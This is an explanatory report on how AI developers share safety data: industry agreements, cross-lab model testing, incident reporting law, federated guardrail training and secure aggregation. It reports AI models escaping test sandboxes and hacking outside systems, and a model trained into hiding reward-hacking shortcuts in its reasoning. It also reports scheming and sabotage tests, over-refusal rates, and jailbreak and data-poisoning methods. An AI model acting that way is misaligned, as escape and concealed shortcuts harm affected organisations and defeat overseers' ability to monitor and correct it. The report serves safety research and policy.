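A regulator can also set a common data format, often for reasons other than sharing. From December 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration required companies to submit new animal studies in a standard electronic form called SEND, so many recent studies were already in a common format when eTRANSAFE asked for data. The companies that trained OpenFold3 together did not start with data in a common format, and they found preparing their files harder than running the training. AI developers could avoid much of that work if a regulator, or their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, chose a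 format for incident reports before large archives build up in different formats.

The FAA's offer of immunity would be harder to copy for AI. Pilots value it because the FAA can otherwise take away their licences. A regulator with few powers over AI developers could promise them little in exchange for their reports.

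## What safety information do AI developers share with each other now?

AI developers publish a lot about how their models behave. Six large companies also privately share information about attacks and warnings of threats, under an agreement they signed in March 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how much they share this way. There is no public sign that developers show each other full incident reports or let each other test models before release.

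### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work on the most serious risks from advanced AI. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year working out with the members' lawyers and technical experts what the companies could share. The resulting agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information:

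- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone get round a model's safeguards or make it malfunction. Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can tell each other who the attackers may be, how they get in and what technical traces they leave.
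- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

This agreement clearly covers red-teaming data, and it covers evaluation results if they concern a dangerous capability. Incident reports have no category of their own, so a developer would share one only if the incident exposed a vulnerability, a threat or a dangerous capability. The agreement probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions, because it is limited to major risks to national security and public safety.

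The Frontier Model Forum began by alerting researchers when another member published work on the problems they studied. It did this when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. The Forum has since built a confidential channel, which it describes in its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The channel connects the teams at each company that work directly on a given risk. They may use what they receive for nine purposes, all limited to safety and security.

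Suppose OpenAI shares 500 prompts that get its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Anthropic could test its own model on them, train a filter to recognise them, or generate similar examples and train the model to refuse them. It could not use them to make its model better at biology in general.

The Forum mentions no cryptography that would hide a contribution from the companies receiving it, so members appear to send each other the material itself. If so, secrecy depends on contracts and controlled access. As in MELLODDY, private misuse would be hard to detect. A researcher who reads about a rival's weakness will remember it, and the rival would struggle to prove that the researcher had used it to build a product.

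### What the Forum says has passed through it

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It said they had also used the agreement to jointly develop guidance on how models should answer questions about biology and hacking that have both harmless and harmful uses, along with data sets for testing the answers. This is the closest that AI developers have publicly come to what the drug companies did, although they produced guidance and a test rather than a model.

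The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it has not published the agreement or described any of those improvements. Outsiders do not know how many items the members have shared, whether all six contribute, how quickly a warning reaches the others, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an advocacy group's comparison of AI companies, says the details of how the agreement is used are unclear. The Forum's later statements have clarified little.

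Some of this secrecy is necessary to keep attackers from learning jailbreaks that work. But the Forum could publish totals without exposing anyone, as NASA does for the reports it collects from pilots. Until it does, its record shows that the companies have found a lawful way to share attacks but doesn't show whether they share many.

### Sharing warnings about copying

The members have at least one strong reason to use the channel, because a competitor can copy a commercial AI model by training another model on its answers. This method, called distillation, is also how Lhasa's Effiris platform trains its student models. Developers often distil their own models but object when a competitor does it against their terms of service. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all recently published information about such "distillation attacks" on their services.

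Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. As with money laundering, someone who spreads requests across several companies may look like an ordinary customer to each one.

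The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, also presents this as a safety matter. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he told a US House subcommittee in June that a model trained on another model's outputs can acquire that model's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign governments could then use those abilities against the United States, and so could any criminal if the copying company releases its model openly. Meserole asked for clearer antitrust guidance, particularly on distillation.

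The safety argument is reasonable, but the companies would have wanted to stop the copying anyway, because they lose customers to it and an outsider is doing it. So this cooperation is weak evidence that they would also tell each other about failures that were their own fault.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, two of the Forum's members, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. They published the results in August (OpenAI, 2025).

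OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the same public API that customers use. Neither company needed the other's model weights. Both relaxed some safeguards outside their models that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI compared the Claude models with four of its own, including o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer.

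| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
| --- | --- |
| Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without looking them up | The Claude models refused as many as 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made more false statements |
| Scheming against users or developers | o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least; Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on |

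Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The companies also used SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can sabotage a task without anyone noticing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that the Claude models succeeded more often.

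These comparisons are rough, and OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from them. OpenAI's red-teamers had found some of the hostile conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI then replayed them unchanged against Claude. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 on that test, but people attacking Claude directly might have found other weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, the grading software made mistakes, and after OpenAI allowed for them, the Claude models did about as well as o3.

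Still, each company learned how its models behaved in situations its own staff had not thought of. Anthropic's tests included unusual subjects such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and OpenAI said these gave it more confidence in its models' behavior outside the areas it normally checks. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought common tools and standards would make the next round easier.

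The exercise covered only models that were already on sale. Anthropic left out o3-pro, a more powerful version of o3, because it did not work with Anthropic's testing software, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Commercial secrecy would explain the choice just as well.

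A company that tests a rival's model through a public interface also reveals its test questions, because they arrive on the rival's servers. Anthropic could in principle have stored OpenAI's prompts and trained its next model on them, which would have made them useless as a test. Each company had to trust the other not to do this, even though their commercial relations were strained. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow safety testing.

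### Publishing for everyone

Much of what developers know about each other's safety work comes from publications anyone can read. Developers commonly publish a long safety report with a major new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's safeguards, its potential to help people make weapons or hack computers, tests by outside experts, and whether the model notices that it is being tested and deliberately does badly.

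Developers sometimes publish their mistakes too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results and penalising bad ones, and a model may learn to earn the reward through a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Many models write out their reasoning first, so developers can read it to find shortcuts.

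The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had trained the model not to mention shortcuts, which made its reasoning less useful to the people checking it.

Competitors can learn a lot from this account because the mistake is easy to miss. A developer who made it would see fewer shortcuts in the model's reasoning and might conclude that the training had worked. Google had little reason to keep the mistake secret, since the account gave away no weights, data or customer records and supported the company's policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

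A company has less choice about disclosing a problem when an outsider discovers it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, detected an attack on its systems in 2026. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in a sandbox, and they had escaped and searched for the answers to the test. Anthropic found that its models had also escaped. Including the Meta case that NPR reported in August, models from three of the Forum's six members have attacked or reached systems outside a test.

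This resembles the United crew's near miss six weeks before the TWA crash. A detailed warning from the first company to have trouble with its sandbox might have helped the others. The Forum's agreement would allow such a warning, since it lists both hacking and autonomous behaviour as capabilities of concern. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them sent one before the news became public.

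### Reporting to governments

Reporting an incident to a government does not automatically inform other developers, because the information goes only to the authority. The Frontier Model Forum stresses this difference in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a workshop at NIST. The Forum says that it takes no part in mandatory reporting, and warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a duty to report to a regulator.

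The EU imposes the broadest reporting duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice that accompanies the Act gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. In the United States, a 2025 California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives in immediate danger. The office must publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year from 2027.

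These rules may not cover failures during testing. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the EU Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Commission may disagree. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Investigations may well be justified, but other companies will notice that they followed disclosure.

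Both systems could easily fail to capture near misses. The Forum argues that near misses belong in voluntary channels, because many minor reports would make it harder for regulators to spot the serious ones. That is plausible, though the Forum's members also benefit from narrow reporting duties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, treats near misses and voluntary channels as matters that require deliberate decisions from a reporting system's designers. AI has no equivalent, open to all developers, of NASA's reporting system.

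The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, does not obviously fill this gap. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors may see failures at several companies, but these steps do not give the companies a way to warn each other.

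The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, modelled on those that banks and power companies use to warn each other about cyber-attacks. It would mainly share information about security threats to critical infrastructure. Meserole, who runs one of the existing channels for sharing safety information, told Congress that strengthening them would be faster than building new institutions. He has an interest in that conclusion, but companies do take time to trust a new organisation.

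The other proposal comes from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the companies hoped to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. A common standard for incident reports would make them much easier to compare. The companies have not explained how they would enforce it, or whether members would see each other's reports.

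### Who is left out

The Forum's agreement at first covered sharing only among its six members. Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, have signed the White House accord but do not belong to the Forum. France's Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not members either. In February 2026 the Forum said it would try sharing with other leading AI companies, and in May it was still working on this.

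Chinese companies are unlikely to be early candidates for this sharing, since some of it aims to stop them from copying American models. But their models face many of the same attacks. Several of these companies also release their weights publicly, and they cannot recall a downloaded model when someone finds a new flaw in it. Withholding information about a jailbreak from them may protect a commercial lead, but it leaves their users exposed to the attack.

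Developers of open models also have less access to the US government's plans. The White House has written but not published a framework for reviewing advanced models, and Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview of it largely excluded open-source developers. Some companies separately launched another industry group for safety and security in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

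### Which data move

The table sorts the three kinds of safety data by how widely developers are known to share them. The last column lists records that developers have not been publicly reported to share with rivals, though they may share some through the Forum's private channel.

| Kind of data | Published | Shared privately among Forum members | No public sign of sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
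| Incident reports | Accounts of failures that a company chose to disclose or that outsiders discovered | Warnings about attackers and attempts at distillation | Full logs, most near misses, details of test systems |
| Evaluation results | Scores and summaries, mostly for released models | Information about dangerous abilities; joint test sets for biology and hacking | Results for models still in development |
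| Red-teaming data | Selected jailbreaks | Collections of jailbreaks | Complete records of attacks, with the model's answers |

AI developers most readily share safety information about threats from outside attackers or about models already on sale. They hold back records of their own failures and of models still in development, which other developers would need in order to avoid the same mistakes in time.

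## Could AI developers train shared safeguards on private red-teaming data?

AI developers could train a shared safeguard without exposing their main models' weights, because the safeguard can be a separate, much smaller model. In experiments, safeguards trained by federated learning have performed almost as well as those trained on pooled data, although researchers have only simulated the companies involved. However, one dishonest participant can seriously damage the shared safeguard. New attacks also appear faster than rivals could organise a joint training run, and for most attacks it would be simpler to share the prompts themselves.

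### A classifier beside the main model

Companies that offer a chatbot often train it to refuse harmful requests and also add a guardrail, a separate classifier that labels each request, and often the chatbot's answer too, as harmful or harmless. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the guardrail of Sangfor, a Chinese security company. It has 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than the large models that such guardrails protect. Because it works on text alone, it doesn't need access to the main model's weights.

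MELLODDY's division into a common trunk and private heads would suit a joint guardrail well.

| Part | What it does | Who trains it | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trunk | Turns a conversation into a list of numbers that describe it | All the developers | All the developers |
| Shared head | Scores agreed harms, such as help with biological weapons | Developers that contribute examples | The same developers |
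| Private head | Applies one developer's own rules | That developer | That developer |
| Main model | Answers users | Its owner, separately | Nobody else |

The trunk could be an open language model that anyone can download, so every developer would start from the same weights, as federated averaging requires. The developers would not have to retrain the whole model, because a common method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied LoRA to a model with eight billion weights and trained only 3.4 million additional ones. At four bytes per weight, an update of that size is about 14 megabytes, whereas the drug companies training OpenFold3 had to send about two gigabytes.

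Developers need private heads because they disagree about what to block. Sangfor trained its guardrail to stop people getting help with gambling and to catch misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Meta's guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught almost none of this misinformation, and an American developer might not want to block it.

The shared head would work like the optional "catalogue" head that Oldenhof and colleagues describe for standard safety tests. Developers would have to label examples in the same way. If one counts a student's question about growing viruses as dangerous and another doesn't, their updates will train the head toward opposite answers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already written joint guidance on how models should answer questions about biology and hacking, and they could develop it into a labelling manual.

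Developers would not share their main models' weights, but a developer that trains the guardrail on its chatbot's answers as well as users' requests may leave traces of those answers in the updates it shares. It could avoid this by training only on the requests, but the guardrail would then be worse at judging answers.

Developers that share a trunk would also share its blind spots. Every participant would hold a copy, and anyone who stole one could search it for blind spots in private and use them against several developers at once. Each developer would therefore still need its own safeguards.

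### Experiments with simulated companies

The closest experiment to this design concerns teams of AI agents, which are models that can use software tools. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector to recognise when such a team was behaving unsafely, for example because an attacker had planted instructions in something an agent read. They divided the records among four imaginary operators, who trained the detector together over 40 rounds.

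The table shows the chance that a detector rates a random unsafe record as riskier than a random safe one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Test data | Each operator alone (average) | Pooled data | Federated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.67 | 0.70 | **0.73** |
| R-Judge | 0.76 | 0.81 | **0.90** |
| AgentDojo | 0.58 | **0.68** | **0.68** |

Working together helped on all three data sets. The federated detector matched or beat the pooled one, but the pooled detector had an earlier design. Keeping data apart cannot add information, so the advantage probably came from the researchers' other improvements.

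AgentDojo also lets researchers run attacks against working agents and check whether the attacks succeed. Without a detector, 40% succeeded. Detectors trained by single operators reduced the success rate to 32% on average, the pooled detector to 26%, and the federated one to 23%. That reduction is useful, but almost a quarter of the attacks still worked.

Another test is more relevant to AI developers, because they sell different products and face different attacks. Yu and colleagues gave each of the four operators a different kind of data and trained one detector across all four. It scored within 0.03 of a detector trained on pooled data on every kind. Detectors trained only on another operator's kind of data scored between 0.54 and 0.57, so a company could not just rely on a rival's detector.

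However, the joint detector scored only 0.59 on AgentDojo, compared with 0.68 when all four operators had AgentDojo data. One detector for very different products may not suit any of them well. The researchers did not try private heads, which might recover some of the loss.

They did find that the weight given to each operator's data mattered. MELLODDY got its best results by counting every data point equally. In their study, giving each kind of data equal weight raised the score by 0.08 on R-Judge and 0.07 on AgentDojo, because the larger data sets no longer outweighed the smaller ones.

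When each operator had only safe records or only unsafe ones, federated training's score on Agent-SafetyBench fell to 0.58, while pooled training stayed at about 0.7. Each developer could avoid this problem fairly easily by adding ordinary conversations and known jailbreaks from public collections to its own data.

An earlier test is much less informative because it was too easy to show any difference between federated and pooled training. *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (Jayathilaka, 2025) divided 407 prompts among three imaginary participants. The federated and pooled classifiers both labelled all 102 test prompts correctly.

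None of these experiments involved real competitors. When a researcher splits up one data set, the records already share a format and labeling rules. The drug companies found that making their data consistent in this way was among the hardest parts of their work.

### How one participant can spoil the model

A participant can damage a joint model by training on bad data or altering its update before sending it. Researchers call this poisoning. Poisoning can make the model worse in general or only in cases the attacker chooses.

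Poisoning can be accidental. *FedDetox* (2026) points out that private data often contain toxic text, which can weaken a language model's safety training when participants fine-tune the model together. *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (2025) reports that harmful answers in the training data made a federated model significantly less safe, and that a safety filter helped. Such a filter wouldn't suit a guardrail, which has to learn from harmful examples. For a guardrail, the more likely accident is a batch of wrong labels.

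Tao and colleagues measured how deliberate poisoning affects a chatbot. They simulated ten participants with 500 examples each and picked three at random to take part in each of 100 rounds. Some of the ten trained on harmful conversations. The researchers then sent the finished chatbot harmful requests and had an AI judge rate its answers.

| Malicious participants | Answers rated safe | Helpfulness score |
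| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 10 | 76% | 2.7 |
| 2 of 10 | 21% | 3.2 |
| 3 of 10 | 15% | 3.2 |
| 5 of 10 | 8% | 3.3 |

The chatbot's helpfulness score rose slightly, so participants who checked only its helpfulness would have noticed nothing wrong. In a group of six AI developers, one cheat would be 17% of the participants, close to the share that caused most of the damage here.

Poisoning can also be selective. In a test described in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), 10% of the participants made a federated chatbot refuse between 59% and 66% of requests about a group of people they had targeted. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of a jailbreak classifier's training data and made it block 95% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT, but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. Their attacker was an outsider rather than a participant in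 joint training, so an honest developer could pass on poison that its own users had planted.

### Why secure aggregation hides the culprit

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes two main kinds of defence. Robust aggregation replaces the average with something less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median. Filtering tries to identify suspicious participants and exclude them. Attackers have responded by designing poisoned updates that look ordinary.

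Robust aggregation helped little in tests by Tao and colleagues. When three of ten participants were malicious, between 11% and 21% of the model's answers were safe under seven existing defences, most of them robust aggregation methods, compared with 15% under plain averaging. The researchers' own filter raised the figure to as much as 77%. It judges each participant's update with a small classifier trained beforehand on examples of honest and malicious updates. The researchers trained the classifier on the same kinds of harmful data that the attackers used, so a new kind of attack might get past it.

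*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that detects tampering in water supplies. Plain averaging, the median and a limit on the size of updates all let every poisoned update through. A method that compared each update with one computed from a small, trusted data set let through 8% to 11%. AI developers could build such a data set from public prompts whose labels they all accept.

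Both successful methods examine each participant's update separately, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. *SLVR* (2025) explains that a server that never sees individual updates cannot check them before adding them up. The developers could test the joint model after each round and discard it if it was bad, but they would not know whose update had spoiled it. Leaving out one company at a time to find the culprit would also reveal what each company had contributed.

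Cryptographers are working on ways around this conflict. *SLVR* proposes that participants use their own private data to check the updates without seeing them. *ByzSFL* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact about a number without revealing it. For example, a participant could prove that its update is no larger than an agreed limit. However, such a limit stopped nothing in the water test, so the proof would have to cover something more informative than size.

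### Would a cheat mainly harm itself?

In its risk analysis, MELLODDY assumed that a participant that cheated would mainly damage its own model. Oldenhof and colleagues add the condition that the cheating participant must need a good model itself.

*Together or Alone* (Pejó, Tang and Biczók, 2017) divided collections of film ratings between two imaginary companies. Each company could protect its data by deleting some ratings or adding noise to them, which reduced its own accuracy more than the other's. The companies wanted privacy, and the model gave them no reward for harming each other. The paper left competing companies to future work. The loss of accuracy was also indiscriminate, unlike data poisoning that targets one rival's name.

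Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, studied companies that gain when their rivals' models get worse. In their analysis, a cheat can send a false update and then correct for it privately. Suppose companies A, B and C have honest updates of 5, 2 and −1, which average 2. Company A adds 9 to its update and sends 14:

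$$\frac{14 + 2 - 1}{3} = 5$$

B and C now use the wrong value, 5, which damages their models. A knows that its lie raised the average by 9 ÷ 3 = 3, so it subtracts 3 and uses the correct value, 2, in its own model.

This trick works perfectly only with a single round. In later rounds, B and C compute their updates from the spoiled model, and A cannot easily work out what they would have sent otherwise. So MELLODDY's argument has some force for training that takes a thousand rounds. It is much weaker for a company that doesn't need the joint model, such as a developer that already has a good guardrail.

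Dorner and colleagues suggest fining each company in proportion to the squared distance between its update $m_i$ and the average $\bar{m}$:

$$\text{fine}_i = C\,\lVert m_i - \bar{m} \rVert^2$$

If A is honest, its update is 3 away from the average, so its fine is 9 times the constant $C$. If it sends 14, its update is 9 away and its fine is 81 times $C$. The companies divide the fines among themselves, so in the researchers' model an honest company can expect to pay nothing overall. In tests on handwriting and tweets, honesty was the most profitable choice when the fines were large enough.

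Fines of this kind have two drawbacks for AI developers. Calculating them requires either access to the individual updates or more cryptography. They also penalise any developer whose data are consistently unusual, even though the others may need those data most.

A rational competitor would be more tempted to make rivals' guardrails too strict than too lax. Customers annoyed by a guardrail that blocks harmless requests may switch to the competitor's product. But a guardrail that misses requests for help with biological weapons endangers everyone, and a disaster at one developer could bring stricter rules for all of them. Developers could watch for cheating that makes the joint guardrail too strict by regularly testing it on harmless requests about each participant and its products.

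### Attacks that change within days

Sangfor's guardrail needed updates for 15 new threats in about two months of 2026. Its staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each. Ming and colleagues built a largely automatic system that takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of human work. It handled 14 of the 15. According to Huang and colleagues, Anthropic's safeguards also use this kind of rapid retraining.

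MELLODDY did one large training run a year, after an audit of about five weeks. At the rate Sangfor experienced, eight or nine new threats would appear during the audit alone.

The computing need not take long. Tao and colleagues completed a full simulated run of 100 rounds in just over two and a half hours. Real companies would be slower because they would have to wait for one another, but most of the delay would come from audits, approvals and disagreements over labels. If the developers audited the software once and then left it unchanged, they might be able to retrain the trunk every week.

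Between joint runs, each developer could retrain its private head on new attacks without the others. That would work only if the trunk's description of a conversation already captured the features that made the attack recognisable. Sangfor retrains its whole guardrail each time, which suggests that adjusting the head might not be enough for a truly new form of attack.

### Handing over the prompts

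Sangfor's experience also shows that a developer needs few examples of a new threat. For each one, its staff write a description and collect at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and the system keeps mainly those that the current guardrail classifies wrongly or with low confidence. For one threat, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, retraining raised the guardrail's score from 73 to 97 out of 100 on test examples drawn mostly from real customer traffic. The retrained guardrail also scored 94 on a separate set that the researchers made using a published version of the attack.

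An earlier study, *Rapid Response* (2024), compared five ways of responding to a new jailbreak after seeing a few examples of it. Fine-tuning the guardrail reduced the success of similar attacks the most and had the smallest effect on harmless requests.

If 30 examples and a description are enough, one developer can send them to another in a single message. The recipient doesn't need the same trunk or labels, and the developers don't have to be online at the same time. The recipient's staff can also read the examples and reject any that look wrong, which they couldn't do with a masked update. This inspection gives only partial protection, because Huang and colleagues designed their poisoned examples to pass as genuine attacks, but it is better than none. The Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange collections of jailbreaks, so they have a channel and an agreement for doing this.

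Developers can often share an attack without sharing the dangerous request inside it. Ming and colleagues distinguish threats that are new in form from those new in content. Most jailbreaks are new only in form, since they disguise a familiar kind of request. A developer can describe the disguise and demonstrate it on a harmless request, and the recipient can apply it to harmful requests from its own collection.

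### What developers cannot hand over

Federated training is more useful when the content itself is too sensitive to share, and users' conversations are the clearest case. They show how people misuse a model, including approaches that no red-team has thought of, but they also contain personal details and customers' business secrets. The records of AI agents are just as sensitive because, as Yu and colleagues note, they include private prompts, the output of software tools and companies' internal procedures. Converting the text into embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent meaning, would not help, because researchers can turn these back into almost the original words.

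Real conversations might also help with languages that models write poorly. Sangfor's automatic system failed on only one threat, an attack in a language with little written material to train on, so the models that wrote the training examples were weak in it. A rival with many users who speak that language might have plenty of real examples.

Hazardous material is the other case. A guardrail against biological weapons has to distinguish dangerous questions from legitimate ones that look very similar, so the most useful training examples are realistic and detailed. A developer would be reluctant to send copies to five other companies, any of which could leak them. With federated training, each developer would keep its own examples.

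The protection would be incomplete in both cases, because every participant would hold the trunk and could attempt membership inference on it or try to make it reproduce private text. Developers would still need to remove personal details and the most dangerous technical steps before training, and their privacy terms would have to allow them to use the conversations.

None of the experiments compared federated training on private conversations with exchanging a few dozen prompts, so it is unclear how much the extra effort would gain. A developer with several products could get a first estimate without involving rivals by running a simulation on its own conversations, as MELLODDY's companies did on their own data.

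## Could AI developers compare incidents and evaluation results without revealing them?

AI developers could compare some of their safety data without showing it to each other or training a joint model. They can use cryptography to add up their incident counts or find attackers that two of them have in common, and a trusted execution environment can run one organisation's secret test on another's secret model. Google took part in pilots of such tests in 2026. However, these methods return only a total, a match or a score, and a developer that wants to avoid repeating another's accident usually needs to know how it happened.

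### Adding up incidents

Suppose five developers, A to E, had 3, 0, 7, 1 and 4 incidents last quarter. They want to know the total, but none wants to show the others its count. They could use pairwise masks, as the drug companies did, but there is a simpler method for a single number. A picks a random number from 0 to 99, here 62, adds its count and passes the result to B. Each of the other developers then adds its count and passes the new result on. If a result goes above 99, they subtract 100.

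| Company | Incidents | Number received | Number passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | | 62 + 3 = 65 |
| B | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 7 | 65 | 72 |
| D | 1 | 72 | 73 |
| E | 4 | 73 | 77 |

Company E passes 77 back to A, which subtracts the starting number, 62, and announces the total, 15. The other companies learn nothing from the number they receive because only A knows the starting number.

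The weakness is that C's two neighbours can cheat. If B tells D that it passed on 65, D can subtract this from the 72 it received and learn that C had seven incidents. With pairwise masks, all four other companies would have to work together to learn C's count, and no method can prevent that.

Each company can compare its own count with the total. Company C learns that it had almost as many incidents as the other four together. Company B, which found none, learns that the others found nearly four each on average. B may have safer models or may not have looked as hard.

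A count of incidents across developers would depend on how thoroughly each one had searched its records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. If it had taken part in a count then, it would have reported three in good faith. But the scan had missed some tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic noticed them in August 2026 while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records, of which an initial pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other cases as serious.

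The companies could also add up the number of tests they ran to turn the incident total into a rate. But a secure sum cannot check the numbers companies enter, so a company with seven incidents could enter zero without the others knowing.

### How much noise can the total bear?

If the five companies published their total, an outsider who knew four of the counts could work out the fifth. Differential privacy would reduce this risk by adding random noise to the total.

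For a count, the noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which produces mostly small values and occasionally a large one. The size of the noise depends on $\Delta$, the most that the thing they want to hide could change the total, and on the privacy limit ε:

$$\text{scale} = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{2} \times \text{scale}$$

One incident can change the total by 1. A company's whole count could change it by any amount, so the companies would first have to agree on a maximum, such as 10. The table shows what happens to the total of 15 when ε is 1.

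| What the noise hides | Scale | Standard deviation | Where 95% of published totals would fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One incident | 1 | 1.4 | 12 to 18 |
| One company's whole count | 10 | 14 | −15 to 45 |

The total stays useful if the noise only has to hide one incident, but hiding a company's whole count takes so much noise that the total becomes useless. About one published total in nine would be below zero. This is because there are only five companies. If nearly a hundred companies reported three incidents each, the same noise would typically change the total by about 5%.

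A company will usually care more about hiding its whole count than one incident. Company C, for example, would probably not mind if outsiders suspected it had six incidents rather than seven. Five developers would therefore do better to share the exact total only among themselves, under a contract, than to publish a total that properly protects each company's count.

### Why hashing a list of attackers does not hide it

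Two developers cannot learn from a total whether the same people are attacking both of them. To find out, they would have to compare lists of suspicious internet addresses, payment accounts or other identifiers. Most of the people on such a list may be innocent customers, so a developer would not want to hand it over.

The developers could hash the identifiers, as MELLODDY's companies did with their molecules, then exchange the hashes and look for matches.

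Hashing does not hide identifiers that are easy to guess. IPv4, the older and still very common type of internet address, has only $2^{32}$ possible values, or about 4.3 billion. A modern graphics card can compute billions of hashes per second, so a developer could hash every possible address within seconds or minutes and match the results against its rival's list.

Mixing a shared secret into the hash would stop outsiders from trying every address, but both developers would know the secret, so either could still do it. The drug companies did not have this problem because each used its hashes only to sort its own molecules and did not send them to the others.

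### Private set intersection, step by step

Private set intersection solves the problem by giving each company its own secret. A common version relies on the fact that raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order:

$$(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a$$

Suppose company A has the identifiers 5 and 8 on its list, and company B has 8 and 12. A's secret power is 3 and B's is 5. After every calculation, they divide by 23 and keep only the remainder.

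1. A raises its numbers to the power of 3. The 5 becomes 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, and the 8 becomes 512, which leaves 6. A sends 10 and 6 to B.
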